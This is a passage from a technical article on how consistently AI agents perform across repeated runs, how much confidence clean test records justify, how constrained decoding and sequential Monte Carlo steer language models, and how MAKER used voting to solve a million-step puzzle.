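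Faults in the test program can also distort measurements of consistency. When the team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could get the correct answers from a nearby file or public websites, and that they failed every task involving an Excel file because a software import was missing. Both problems would have made the agents look more consistent than they were. The team fixed them before producing the final results.

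### Coding agents and tool-calling agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured variation on a larger scale. Each coding agent attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. In these tasks, an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source program. With three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings for each model, this came to 60,000 runs.

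In each of the twelve set-ups, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a company runs its new agent once and reports a two-point improvement, the improvement may be luck.

To estimate pass@5 and pass^5 from ten runs, Bjarnason and colleagues considered every set of five runs that one could pick from the ten. For a task with c successes in m runs,

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

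where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then averaged over the tasks. For example, if seven of ten runs succeeded, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so pass^5 for this task is 0.083. Its pass@5 is 1, because only three runs failed and any set of five must include a success.

One agent, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, succeeded in 34.4 percent of runs. It solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5 percent in all five (pass^5). If it had always solved the same tasks, both figures would have been 34.4 percent. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, they would have been about 88 and 0.5 percent. The actual results fall between these extremes because the agent nearly always solves some tasks, never solves others, and solves many only some of the time.

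Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier in any of the set-ups, and it could lower them. DeepSWE-preview's average on the other scaffold fell from 31.4 percent to 20.4 percent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their use of temperature zero may overstate how reliable agents are at ordinary settings, but these results suggest the overstatement could be small.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add the same method to Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and eventually put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. The small change in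 wording led directly to a different first command, but nobody can be sure that it caused the failure.

Variation also occurs in tasks that take only a few steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sequences of tools used in different runs scored 0.87, and the arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time.

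Differences in arguments did little harm. For example, one run might search the contacts for "Alice" and another for "alice", and both would find the same person. Differences in which tools the runs called were a worse sign. When the similarity between tool sequences was 0.90 or higher, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent when it was lower. Yagubyan proposes that developers treat low similarity as a warning, since they can compute it without knowing the right answers.

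That seems useful, with two reservations. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if the agent had called all the tools the task required, so a run that skipped one lowered both similarity and correctness. Yagubyan also reports that 60 percent of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends that monitors watch those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run.

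Vague requests also reduced consistency. The consistency score for arguments was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request for help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on the others. The choice of model made no statistically significant difference to this score. A developer who wants steadier behaviour may get more from rewriting the request than from switching models.

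### Stable averages, unstable tasks

A benchmark's average score can stay steady while results on individual tasks change from run to run, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test cases. The quality index had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Fifteen passed every time, and one never passed.

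Sierra, which developed *τ-bench*, reports that in 2024 agents based on GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and only about 25 percent when they had to solve the same task eight times in a row.

Newer evidence is mixed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one agent solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. When several agents attempted a set of 50 tasks, the most consistent agent's scores changed between runs on 18 percent of the tasks, and the least consistent agent's on 46 percent.

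*cua-speedrun* (2026) found far less variation in GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study. The test used 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Its outcome consistency is 0.97 by the Princeton formula. Some of this consistency may come from the tasks being easy for such a strong model. Still, the six consistent failures are much easier to investigate than intermittent ones.

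### Will better models make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that capability guarantees reliability only at 100 percent accuracy. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. They argue that today's agents are far from that on realistic benchmarks, and that researchers keep building harder ones. Until agents reach 100 percent, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the two 80 percent agents above.

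Greater capability improves consistency more than this reply suggests. The lower limit on consistency, (2A − 1)², rises from 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy to 0.96 at 99 percent. The results from GAIA's most accurate agents and from GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. But consistency is not the only concern. An agent that fails on 1 percent of a million requests fails 10,000 times, and its operator needs to know which requests failed and how much damage the failures did.

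Rabanser and colleagues estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They concede that reliability would reach 100 percent within about three years if it kept rising linearly. But they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent would take as much effort as going from 90 to 99. They wrote this before the latest models came out, and nobody yet has enough data to settle which projection is right.

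People also give better models harder work. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models had "time horizons" of up to 27 hours, where a model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. However quickly horizons grow, a team that assigns tasks as long as its model's horizon should expect half of them to fail. The horizon also doesn't show whether the model always solves the same half of those tasks or has an even chance on each one.

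How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its job. For brainstorming, variation is an advantage. Programmers review a coding assistant's suggestions, so they can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds on its own.

### What a clean test record can show

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which is a stricter standard than any of the Princeton metrics. Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to measure this probability. An agent may encounter web pages and requests that no designer foresaw, so nobody can list its operating conditions completely. People may also disagree about what counts as a failure, for example when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule.

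Even with a clear definition of failure, testing can support only limited claims. Suppose an agent fails with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this is below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, so a tester can rule out that value of q with 95 percent confidence. Solving for the largest q that survives gives

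q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that has run 300 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent. Showing 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999 percent takes about 300,000.

The approximation is poor for very small n, but the exact formula shows that a task that succeeds in all five runs could still have a failure rate of 45 percent. If some runs fail, a confidence interval shows how uncertain the success rate is. Ortin recommends the Wilson interval, which works well even when the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. For four successes in five runs, it extends from 38 to 96 percent. Ortin also advises testers to keep running a task until the interval is narrow enough for their purpose, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance.

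The rule applies only if the test runs resemble the agent's real work. If an agent passed all 26 airline tasks five times each, its 130 successes would cover only 26 situations, so they would not be 130 independent pieces of evidence about how it would handle new customers. If each task counts as one observation, the agent could still fail up to 11 percent of similar tasks.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

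Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm that rate for software. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

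Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the problem. Engineers can fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the extrapolation is not accurate enough to establish such low failure rates. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version failed independently once in 100,000 hours, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often they do so at these low rates would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

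Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean record. Suppose a program has run for t hours without a failure, and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate. With a flat prior (every failure rate equally plausible at the start), Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will survive another s hours as

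t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for the next 1,000. It has only a 1 percent chance of working for the next 99,000. To become confident of a billion safe hours, the tester must either observe about that many or start with very strong evidence from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini found that experience with similar products, good development methods and mathematical proof were all valuable, but not enough to justify a figure as extreme as one failure in a billion hours.

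Most AI agents do not need to be as reliable as aircraft, and testing them takes less time than these examples suggest. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task in *cua-speedrun*, so 300,000 runs would take 311 days on one machine, or about three days on a hundred. The harder part is finding enough realistic tasks and marking the results correctly. The original τ-bench had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so it could not have shown whether an agent was right 99.9 percent of the time or only 90 percent.

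### Driverless miles

Gathering this much evidence in the real world can take years. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

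Waymo has now driven about that far. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is much stronger evidence than any agent benchmark provides, although Waymo did the analysis itself and the result depends on comparing its cars with a fair choice of human drivers.

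The mileage alone does not establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same mileage can show a large reduction in injuries while leaving the death rate uncertain.

### When the system changes

The rule of three applies to one system under one set of conditions. If a team runs 3,000 tests without a failure and then changes the prompt, it hasn't tested the new agent. The old results are still some evidence if the team can argue that the change doesn't affect behaviour, but that is hard to do with language models. On GAIA, some agents lost a quarter or more of their accuracy when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same.

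Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about an AI system should rest on results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions should trigger new tests of whatever it could affect. The configuration also includes the documents that an agent searches. For example, a maintenance assistant might retrieve an outdated procedure and present it as current, and a technician might follow it, even though the model, the search tool and the technician each did roughly what people expected.

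The same question applies to Waymo's record, because the company has updated its software during those 270 million miles. Adding up the miles makes sense only if the later versions are at least as safe as the earlier ones. Car makers can support that assumption by replaying past driving situations in simulation before they release an update.

Retesting can become a large part of the cost of running an agent. A team that edits its prompt every week and wants to claim 99.9 percent reliability after each edit would need 3,000 runs a week without a failure. At 90 seconds each, those runs take 75 hours of machine time, not including the time needed to check the results.

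## A language model used inside a probabilistic program

Repeated runs let a team measure how much a model's answers vary. A program can also use that variation by keeping several possible answers, giving each a weight, and working out which fit the known facts. These methods come from probabilistic programming, a field older than language models.

### Drawing values and conditioning on facts

A probabilistic program draws random values, states conditions on them, and asks for the resulting distribution. Bornholt, in *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;*, a short summary of a 2014 paper with the same title, gives an example about a burglar alarm. An earthquake has a probability of 0.0001 and a burglary 0.001, and either one sets off the alarm. The phone works with probability 0.7 after an earthquake and 0.99 otherwise. If the alarm goes off, does the phone still work? In a simplified notation, the program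 is:

```
earthquake = flip(0.0001)
burglary   = flip(0.001)
alarm      = earthquake or burglary
works      = flip(0.7) if earthquake, otherwise flip(0.99)
condition(alarm)
return works
```

The simplest way to get the answer is to run the program many times and discard every run in which the alarm stays silent. Out of a million runs, about 1,100 remain, and the phone works in about 96 percent of them, compared with 99 percent of all runs. The figure is lower because an earthquake occurs in about 1 in 11 of the remaining runs, but in only 1 in 10,000 of all runs.

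Statisticians call the distribution before conditioning the prior and the distribution afterwards the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Discarding the runs that don't fit is called rejection sampling. It is exact, but here it wastes 99.9 percent of the work, so researchers have developed inference algorithms that reach the posterior with fewer runs.

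Several probabilistic programming languages have built-in inference algorithms. Church, an early one, extends a dialect of Lisp and can express almost any probabilistic model. Statisticians use Stan, mainly for models with continuous quantities such as the effect of a drug. Pyro combines probabilistic programs with neural networks, and Gen lets programmers adapt the inference algorithm to their own problem.

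Ordinary code that calls a language model draws one value and treats it as certain. The insurer's program from the first section receives the word "claim" and files the letter as a claim. The model may have given "complaint" a probability of 0.45, but the program has no access to that number.

### A speed that is only an estimate

Programmers made the same mistake with sensors long before they used language models. *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) describes three kinds of bug. The first is "using estimates as facts". The others are calculations that compound the error, and yes-or-no tests on uncertain numbers, which produce false alarms and misses. Bornholt reports a survey of 100 popular phone apps that used GPS, only one of which accounted for the data's uncertainty.

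A fitness app might calculate speed by reading the user's position every five seconds and dividing the distance between readings by the time. A person walking at 3 miles per hour covers about 6.7 metres between readings. If two readings are each wrong by 4 metres in opposite directions, the app may measure 14.7 metres and report 6.6 miles per hour. In data from a real walk, the calculated speed reached 59 miles per hour.

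The app congratulates the user if the speed is above 4, and otherwise tells them to speed up. Bornholt and colleagues' remedy is a data type called Uncertain, which represents a distribution instead of a single number, using a function that returns a new random sample each time the program calls it. When the app divides an uncertain distance by five seconds, the result is an uncertain speed. By default, the test "speed above 4" is then true if the probability that the speed is above 4 is more than 50 percent.

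Programmers can also set their own threshold. The example app tells the user to speed up only if there is at least a 90 percent chance that the speed is below 4, because it would be unfair to scold someone over a random error. If the chance is 70 percent, the app shows neither message. The software decides how many samples to draw by using a sequential test, a method common in clinical trials. The test stops as soon as the answer is clear, so a speed of about 10 takes fewer samples than one close to 4.

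A small average error can cause many wrong decisions. Bornholt describes a neural network that detects edges in images with an average error of 3 percent. When a program tested whether the network's output was above 0.1, 36 percent of the cases that should have failed the test passed it. With the Uncertain type, the programmer could raise the threshold to get fewer false edges, though the program would miss more real ones.

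A language model fits the Uncertain type in one respect, because each call returns a new sample. The insurer could file a letter automatically if one label had a probability above 90 percent and send the rest to a clerk. But the type depends on experts who know how wrong the sensor tends to be. The makers of a GPS receiver can measure this by comparing its readings with surveyed positions. Repeated samples from a language model show only how much its answers vary, so a model that always returned the same wrong label would pass any threshold.

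### Forcing a valid format

Programs most often place a condition on the format of a model's answer. Many developers ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields and values, and supply a schema that lists the fields and the values each may take. The insurer's schema could require a "category" field containing either "claim" or "complaint". For more complicated formats, such as SQL (the database query language), developers write a grammar, a set of rules for how the parts may combine and nest.

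Token masking enforces these rules while the model writes. At each position, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

q(token) = p(token) / L

Here p is the model's own probability and L is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Masking is fast and widely available. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that XGrammar, a masking tool, works inside both SGLang and vLLM. With a mask, a model could not return a category missing from Evans's frozen list.

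However, the mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid output, not on how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 90 percent of the time and with B 10 percent of the time. It then finishes with a valid ending only 1 percent of the time after A, but every time after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of both | Share of valid answers | Share with masking |
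|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

With the mask, 90 percent of answers start with A. If the developer ran the model without a mask and kept only the valid answers, about 8 percent would. The mask allows both first tokens because either can lead to a valid answer. After A, however, it forces an ending that the model would almost never produce on its own.

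In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked an early LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With masking, which blocks tokens that would break the rule, one continuation got stuck at "a 30-yr fixed mortg". The five letters of "mortg" were within the limit, but the model could not complete the word "mortgage" without exceeding it.

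### How large the distortion can get

The damage from masking depends on Z, the probability that the model would follow the format without a mask. In the example, Z is 0.009 + 0.1, or 0.109. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by a number no greater than 1, so it never makes a valid answer less likely than it was without the mask. A valid answer with unmasked probability p should have probability p/Z after conditioning. Masking gives it at least p, which is Z times the correct value. The probability of any outcome under masking therefore differs from the correct one by at most 1 − Z.

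In the example, the limit is 89 percentage points and the actual error is 82. But if a model already follows the schema 98 percent of the time, masking can shift any label's probability by at most 2 points. A team can estimate Z by switching off the mask for a few hundred requests. Many products use simple schemas that a strong model rarely breaks, so the distortion is probably too small to matter for them.

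For harder formats, Özgü and colleagues measured the distortion with Mistral-7B, an older open model, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Masking's divergence from the correct distribution ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 and averaged about 0.16. The example with A and B has a divergence of about 1.8, much higher than that of any of these grammars.

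They also built a correction called SHIM. The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish validly, and then rescales. For A and B, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which are in the right proportion. No one can compute that chance exactly for a realistic grammar, so SHIM estimates it with a small classifier trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs. The classifier reduced the average divergence by a factor of four to five. A simple version took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects itself by repeated sampling. Results on database queries were mixed, with plain masking closest to the correct distribution on one of the four queries. The study measured how closely each method followed the model's own probabilities, and did not test whether the outputs were right.

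### Particles, weights and resampling

Lew and colleagues correct the distortion with sequential Monte Carlo, an algorithm that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The program writes several versions of the answer at once. Each version is called a particle, and each starts with a weight of 1. The program then repeats three steps until every particle is finished:

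1. It extends each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by L, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that point. If L is small, the mask has overruled the model.
3. It resamples by drawing a new set of particles from the old set, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights are usually copied several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear. The new particles all have equal weights, and each copy continues separately.

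At the end, the program picks one finished particle at random, in proportion to weight.

With 1,000 particles, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. Both tokens are allowed, so L is 1 at the first step and the weights don't change. At the second step, L is 0.01 for each A particle and 1 for each B particle. The A particles now have a total weight of 9 and the B particles 100, so the probability of picking A is 9/109, or 8.3 percent, which is correct.

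The result is less accurate with few particles. With only ten, there is a 35 percent chance that none starts with B, and then the program has to return A. Averaged over all cases, it returns A about 39 percent of the time, which is much better than 90 percent but still far from 8 percent. With 50 particles, it returns A about 10 percent of the time.

Lew and colleagues' library, LLaMPPL, implements this algorithm, so a programmer writes only a short Python program that describes one step, such as "sample the next token, then require that the current word has at most five letters". The library manages the particles and reuses the model's computation on any text they share. With the five-letter rule, one continuation of "The Fed says" began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

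Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended the method to conditions that are too slow for a mask. A mask has to judge tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, which is practical for a grammar but not for a check that runs code. A check that affects only the weights has to run just once per particle. Their update is

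new weight = old weight × L × Φ(text after the step) / Φ(text before the step)

where Φ is the score from the slow check. If the check is a simple pass or fail, a particle that fails gets a weight of zero and disappears at the next resampling. The program can therefore abandon a faulty piece of code after three lines instead of finishing it first.

### Tests on plans, molecules, Python and SQL

Loula and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, with ten particles for each problem:

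- **Planning goals:** the model had to translate a description of stacked blocks into a formal goal. The slow check simulated a known plan and tested whether it reached the goal.
- **Molecules:** the model had to write formulas for drug-like molecules, and a chemistry library checked each partial formula. The score measured how drug-like the results were.
- **Python:** the model had to solve data science problems. The check ran the unfinished program on a test case and looked for errors.
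- **SQL:** the model had to turn questions into database queries. The check made sure that each column belonged to the table the query took it from.

The Python task used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the others used Llama 3.1 8B. The Python task needed no mask because its model already wrote grammatical Python. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
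|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, with the slow check at the end | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights and slow check, no resampling | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

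The full method scored highest on every task, but for different reasons. Correcting the distortion from masking helped most on SQL, where it added only about four points. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be less severe for code and formulas than for ordinary English. On planning goals, most of the improvement came from resampling, since the method scored 0.401 without the slow check and 0.419 with it. On molecules, the improvement depended on both the check and resampling.

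The comparison with the model alone favors the method because the method used ten particles and information from the checks. A developer could instead generate ten complete Python programs and discard those that crash, which corresponds to the method without resampling. That version scored 0.346, so checking during the writing added six points. On three of the four tasks, the full method with five particles roughly matched or outperformed the version without resampling with fifty.

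Smaller models gained the most. On Python, an 8B model with the full method scored 0.285, compared with 0.213 for the 70B model alone. On molecules, a 1B model with the full method scored 0.517, far above the 8B model with masking. The exception was SQL, where the 1B model scored only 0.348.

Evidence from 2026 is less favourable. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) tested sequential Monte Carlo on Llama 3.2 1B, again with ten particles. When the task was to list the people, places and organisations in a text, the method raised the score from 0.434 with greedy masking to 0.578, but beam search, which keeps the few most probable texts at each step, reached 0.586 with about a third of the computation. The method lowered the score from 0.339 to 0.236 when the task was to translate English into glosses, a written notation for sign language.

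Tuccio and colleagues were promoting a rival method and designed the checks for sequential Monte Carlo themselves, so better checks might have helped. Still, the result shows that a poorly chosen check can make the output worse than no check. Their own method, which trains the model to do well under a particular grammar, scored 0.577 and 0.554 on these tasks without extra computation per answer. However, developers have to repeat the training whenever they change the grammar.

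*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) continues research on the original approach, using Loula and colleagues' software with small models and yes-or-no conditions.

### One model writes the program for another

Someone has to write the conditions and steps for each new task. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write them. In their system, DisCIPL, a large model called the planner reads the request and writes a LLaMPPL program. A small model, the follower, then generates text under the program's control. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again.

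The planner was GPT-4o and the follower was Llama 3.2 1B, usually with 32 particles. Many tasks required a sentence or paragraph that met strict rules, such as an exact number of characters or certain words in certain positions. In one example, the program forces the word "Glasgow" into its required place. If a particle reads "The year begins" at that point, the model gives "Glasgow" a very low probability as the next word, so the particle's weight drops sharply. Resampling then removes that particle and keeps those in which the word fits naturally.

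Grand and colleagues also wrote a small set of puzzles, such as planning a trip or a shopping list within a budget. The table gives the share of answers that met all the rules.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| Llama with GPT-4o's program | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 99% | 82% |

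GPT-4o was much more reliable at writing a program to enforce the rules than at following them itself. Counting characters is hard for a language model but trivial in Python.

However, a model acting as judge rated the sentences' coherence at only 5.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for Llama alone (whose sentences mostly broke the rules) and 7.7 for o1. The planner's programs also had flaws. On one task, using more than eight particles lowered the success rate, because the program resampled after every word, which removed the particles that contained the required words. The models in this study are old, and o1 was better on all three sets of tasks without any steering. A developer who can use a current reasoning model may not need this method for such tasks, though it could still make a small, cheap model more useful.

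### When the method is worth using

Sequential Monte Carlo needs the model's probabilities for all allowed tokens at every position. Developers can get these from an open model on their own servers, but hosted models rarely provide them in full. Lew and colleagues point out that even where a service offers some control, a program that steers one token at a time would have to resend all the earlier text in a new request for each token.

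The method also needs more computation. Using ten particles requires generating roughly ten answers, although a GPU can process them together. In Loula and colleagues' tests, the slow checks added up to about 31 milliseconds per token on average.

Rejection sampling is simpler and works with any hosted model. The program samples an answer, checks it, and samples again if the check fails. If calls are independent, the accepted answers follow the correct conditional distribution, and the average number of calls is 1/Z. A strong model that passes the check 90 percent of the time needs only 1.1 calls per accepted answer. In Grand and colleagues' study, the small follower succeeded on only 11 percent of the sentences using rejection sampling with 32 attempts. Steering is therefore most useful when valid answers are rare, since retrying is usually enough when they are common.

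### Valid answers that are wrong

An answer can follow the required format and still be false. For example, an invoice program might require a date, and the model might return a correctly formatted date that doesn't appear on the invoice.

Tuccio and colleagues' results show how common such errors can be, since their mask guaranteed that every answer was valid. One task was to classify scientific abstracts by returning a JSON object with a domain and a narrower area, both from fixed lists. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.478 out of 1 on this task and 0.752 on the people, places and organisations task. In Loula and colleagues' SQL test, masking ensured correct syntax, but about 44 percent of the queries still failed or returned the wrong data. Current models are much stronger and would make fewer mistakes, but a mask would not catch the ones that remained.

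By Bayes' rule, a format check cannot make the right label more likely here. Suppose, as in the first section, that a model gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Both labels are on the permitted list, so both always pass the check, and the probability of the right label stays at 0.4.

Now suppose the program also compares the label with the customer's records, and that this test accepts 95 percent of right labels and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the label passes, the probability that it is right is

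0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.76

The second check helps because correct labels pass it more often than wrong ones. A team that wants more accurate answers should therefore look for checks that use outside facts, such as customer records, test results or a simulation.

Even then, 0.76 is a probability of being right only if 0.4 was one too. In the burglar alarm program, a person could check the burglary rate of 0.001 against police records. The 0.4 is the probability that the language model writes that label, which may be far from the share of such labels that are right. Only a calibration test on real cases can measure the difference.

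Loula and colleagues tested whether answers with higher weights were better. They grouped finished particles with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group, and compared the totals with the scores. For the full method, the correlation was about 0.8 on planning goals, molecules and SQL. The weights are therefore useful for choosing among answers, but the correlation does not show that they are calibrated.

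On Python, the correlation was only 0.37, even though the check ran the code. The check detected only errors that stop a program, and a program can finish without one and still calculate the wrong result.

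## A million-step puzzle solved by voting, and why voting often helps less

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts by running several copies of each part and passing on the majority output at every stage. The method works only if each part fails fairly rarely and independently of its copies.

A program can treat a language model in the same way, by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method to solve a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. It called the model several times for each move and made no mistakes.

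### The puzzle

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. MAKER used 20 disks, which took exactly 1,048,575 steps according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory built the system.

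Researchers at Apple had already tested reasoning models on the puzzle by having them write out the whole solution themselves. The models did well with five or six disks and failed completely beyond about eight. By the product rule from the first section, a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right has a 36 percent chance of finishing ten disks and practically no chance of finishing twenty.

### One move per call

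In MAKER, each model call produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, the last move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which both go into the next prompt. The prompt omits all earlier moves, so a long history can't degrade the model's answers.

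For each step, the program keeps sampling answers until one leads every other by k votes. With k = 3, it stops after three answers if they are all the same. If the third differs from the first two, the leading answer needs at least two more votes. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

The program also discards any answer that reaches 750 tokens without finishing or has the wrong format, and samples again before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers in their early experiments, as many developers would, but found that a formatting mistake often meant the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for short answers. In one long answer, the model tried to move disk 2 although disk 1 was lying on top of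 it. It then found three legal moves where there should have been only one according to the instructions, and went back and forth until it hit the token limit.

### How much a lead of k votes buys

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If p is above one half and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

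P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is because swapping right and wrong votes turns any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped sequence. Every winning sequence can be paired with a losing one in this way, so the odds of the right answer winning are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

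With p = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1, and each further vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising k by one therefore allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. For a task of s steps and a target probability t of finishing without an error, the required lead is

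k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote has a 99 percent chance of being correct, a 95 percent chance of completing every step without error requires a lead of four votes for a million steps and six for a billion.

Each vote moves the right answer ahead by one with probability p and back by one with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, and the whole task takes about

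s × k / (2p − 1)

calls. At p = 0.99 and k = 4, that is 4.1 calls per step. A weak model costs far more. At p = 0.6, finishing the puzzle with 95 percent probability would take a lead of 42 and about 210 calls per step.

Larger steps also raise the cost. If each call returns m moves, a vote helps only when all m are right, and the expected cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m − 1). At p = 0.99, asking for ten moves at a time adds 9 percent to the cost, a hundred multiplies it by 2.7, and a thousand multiplies it by about 23,000. These figures don't include a small saving from a lower k.

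### Choosing a cheap model

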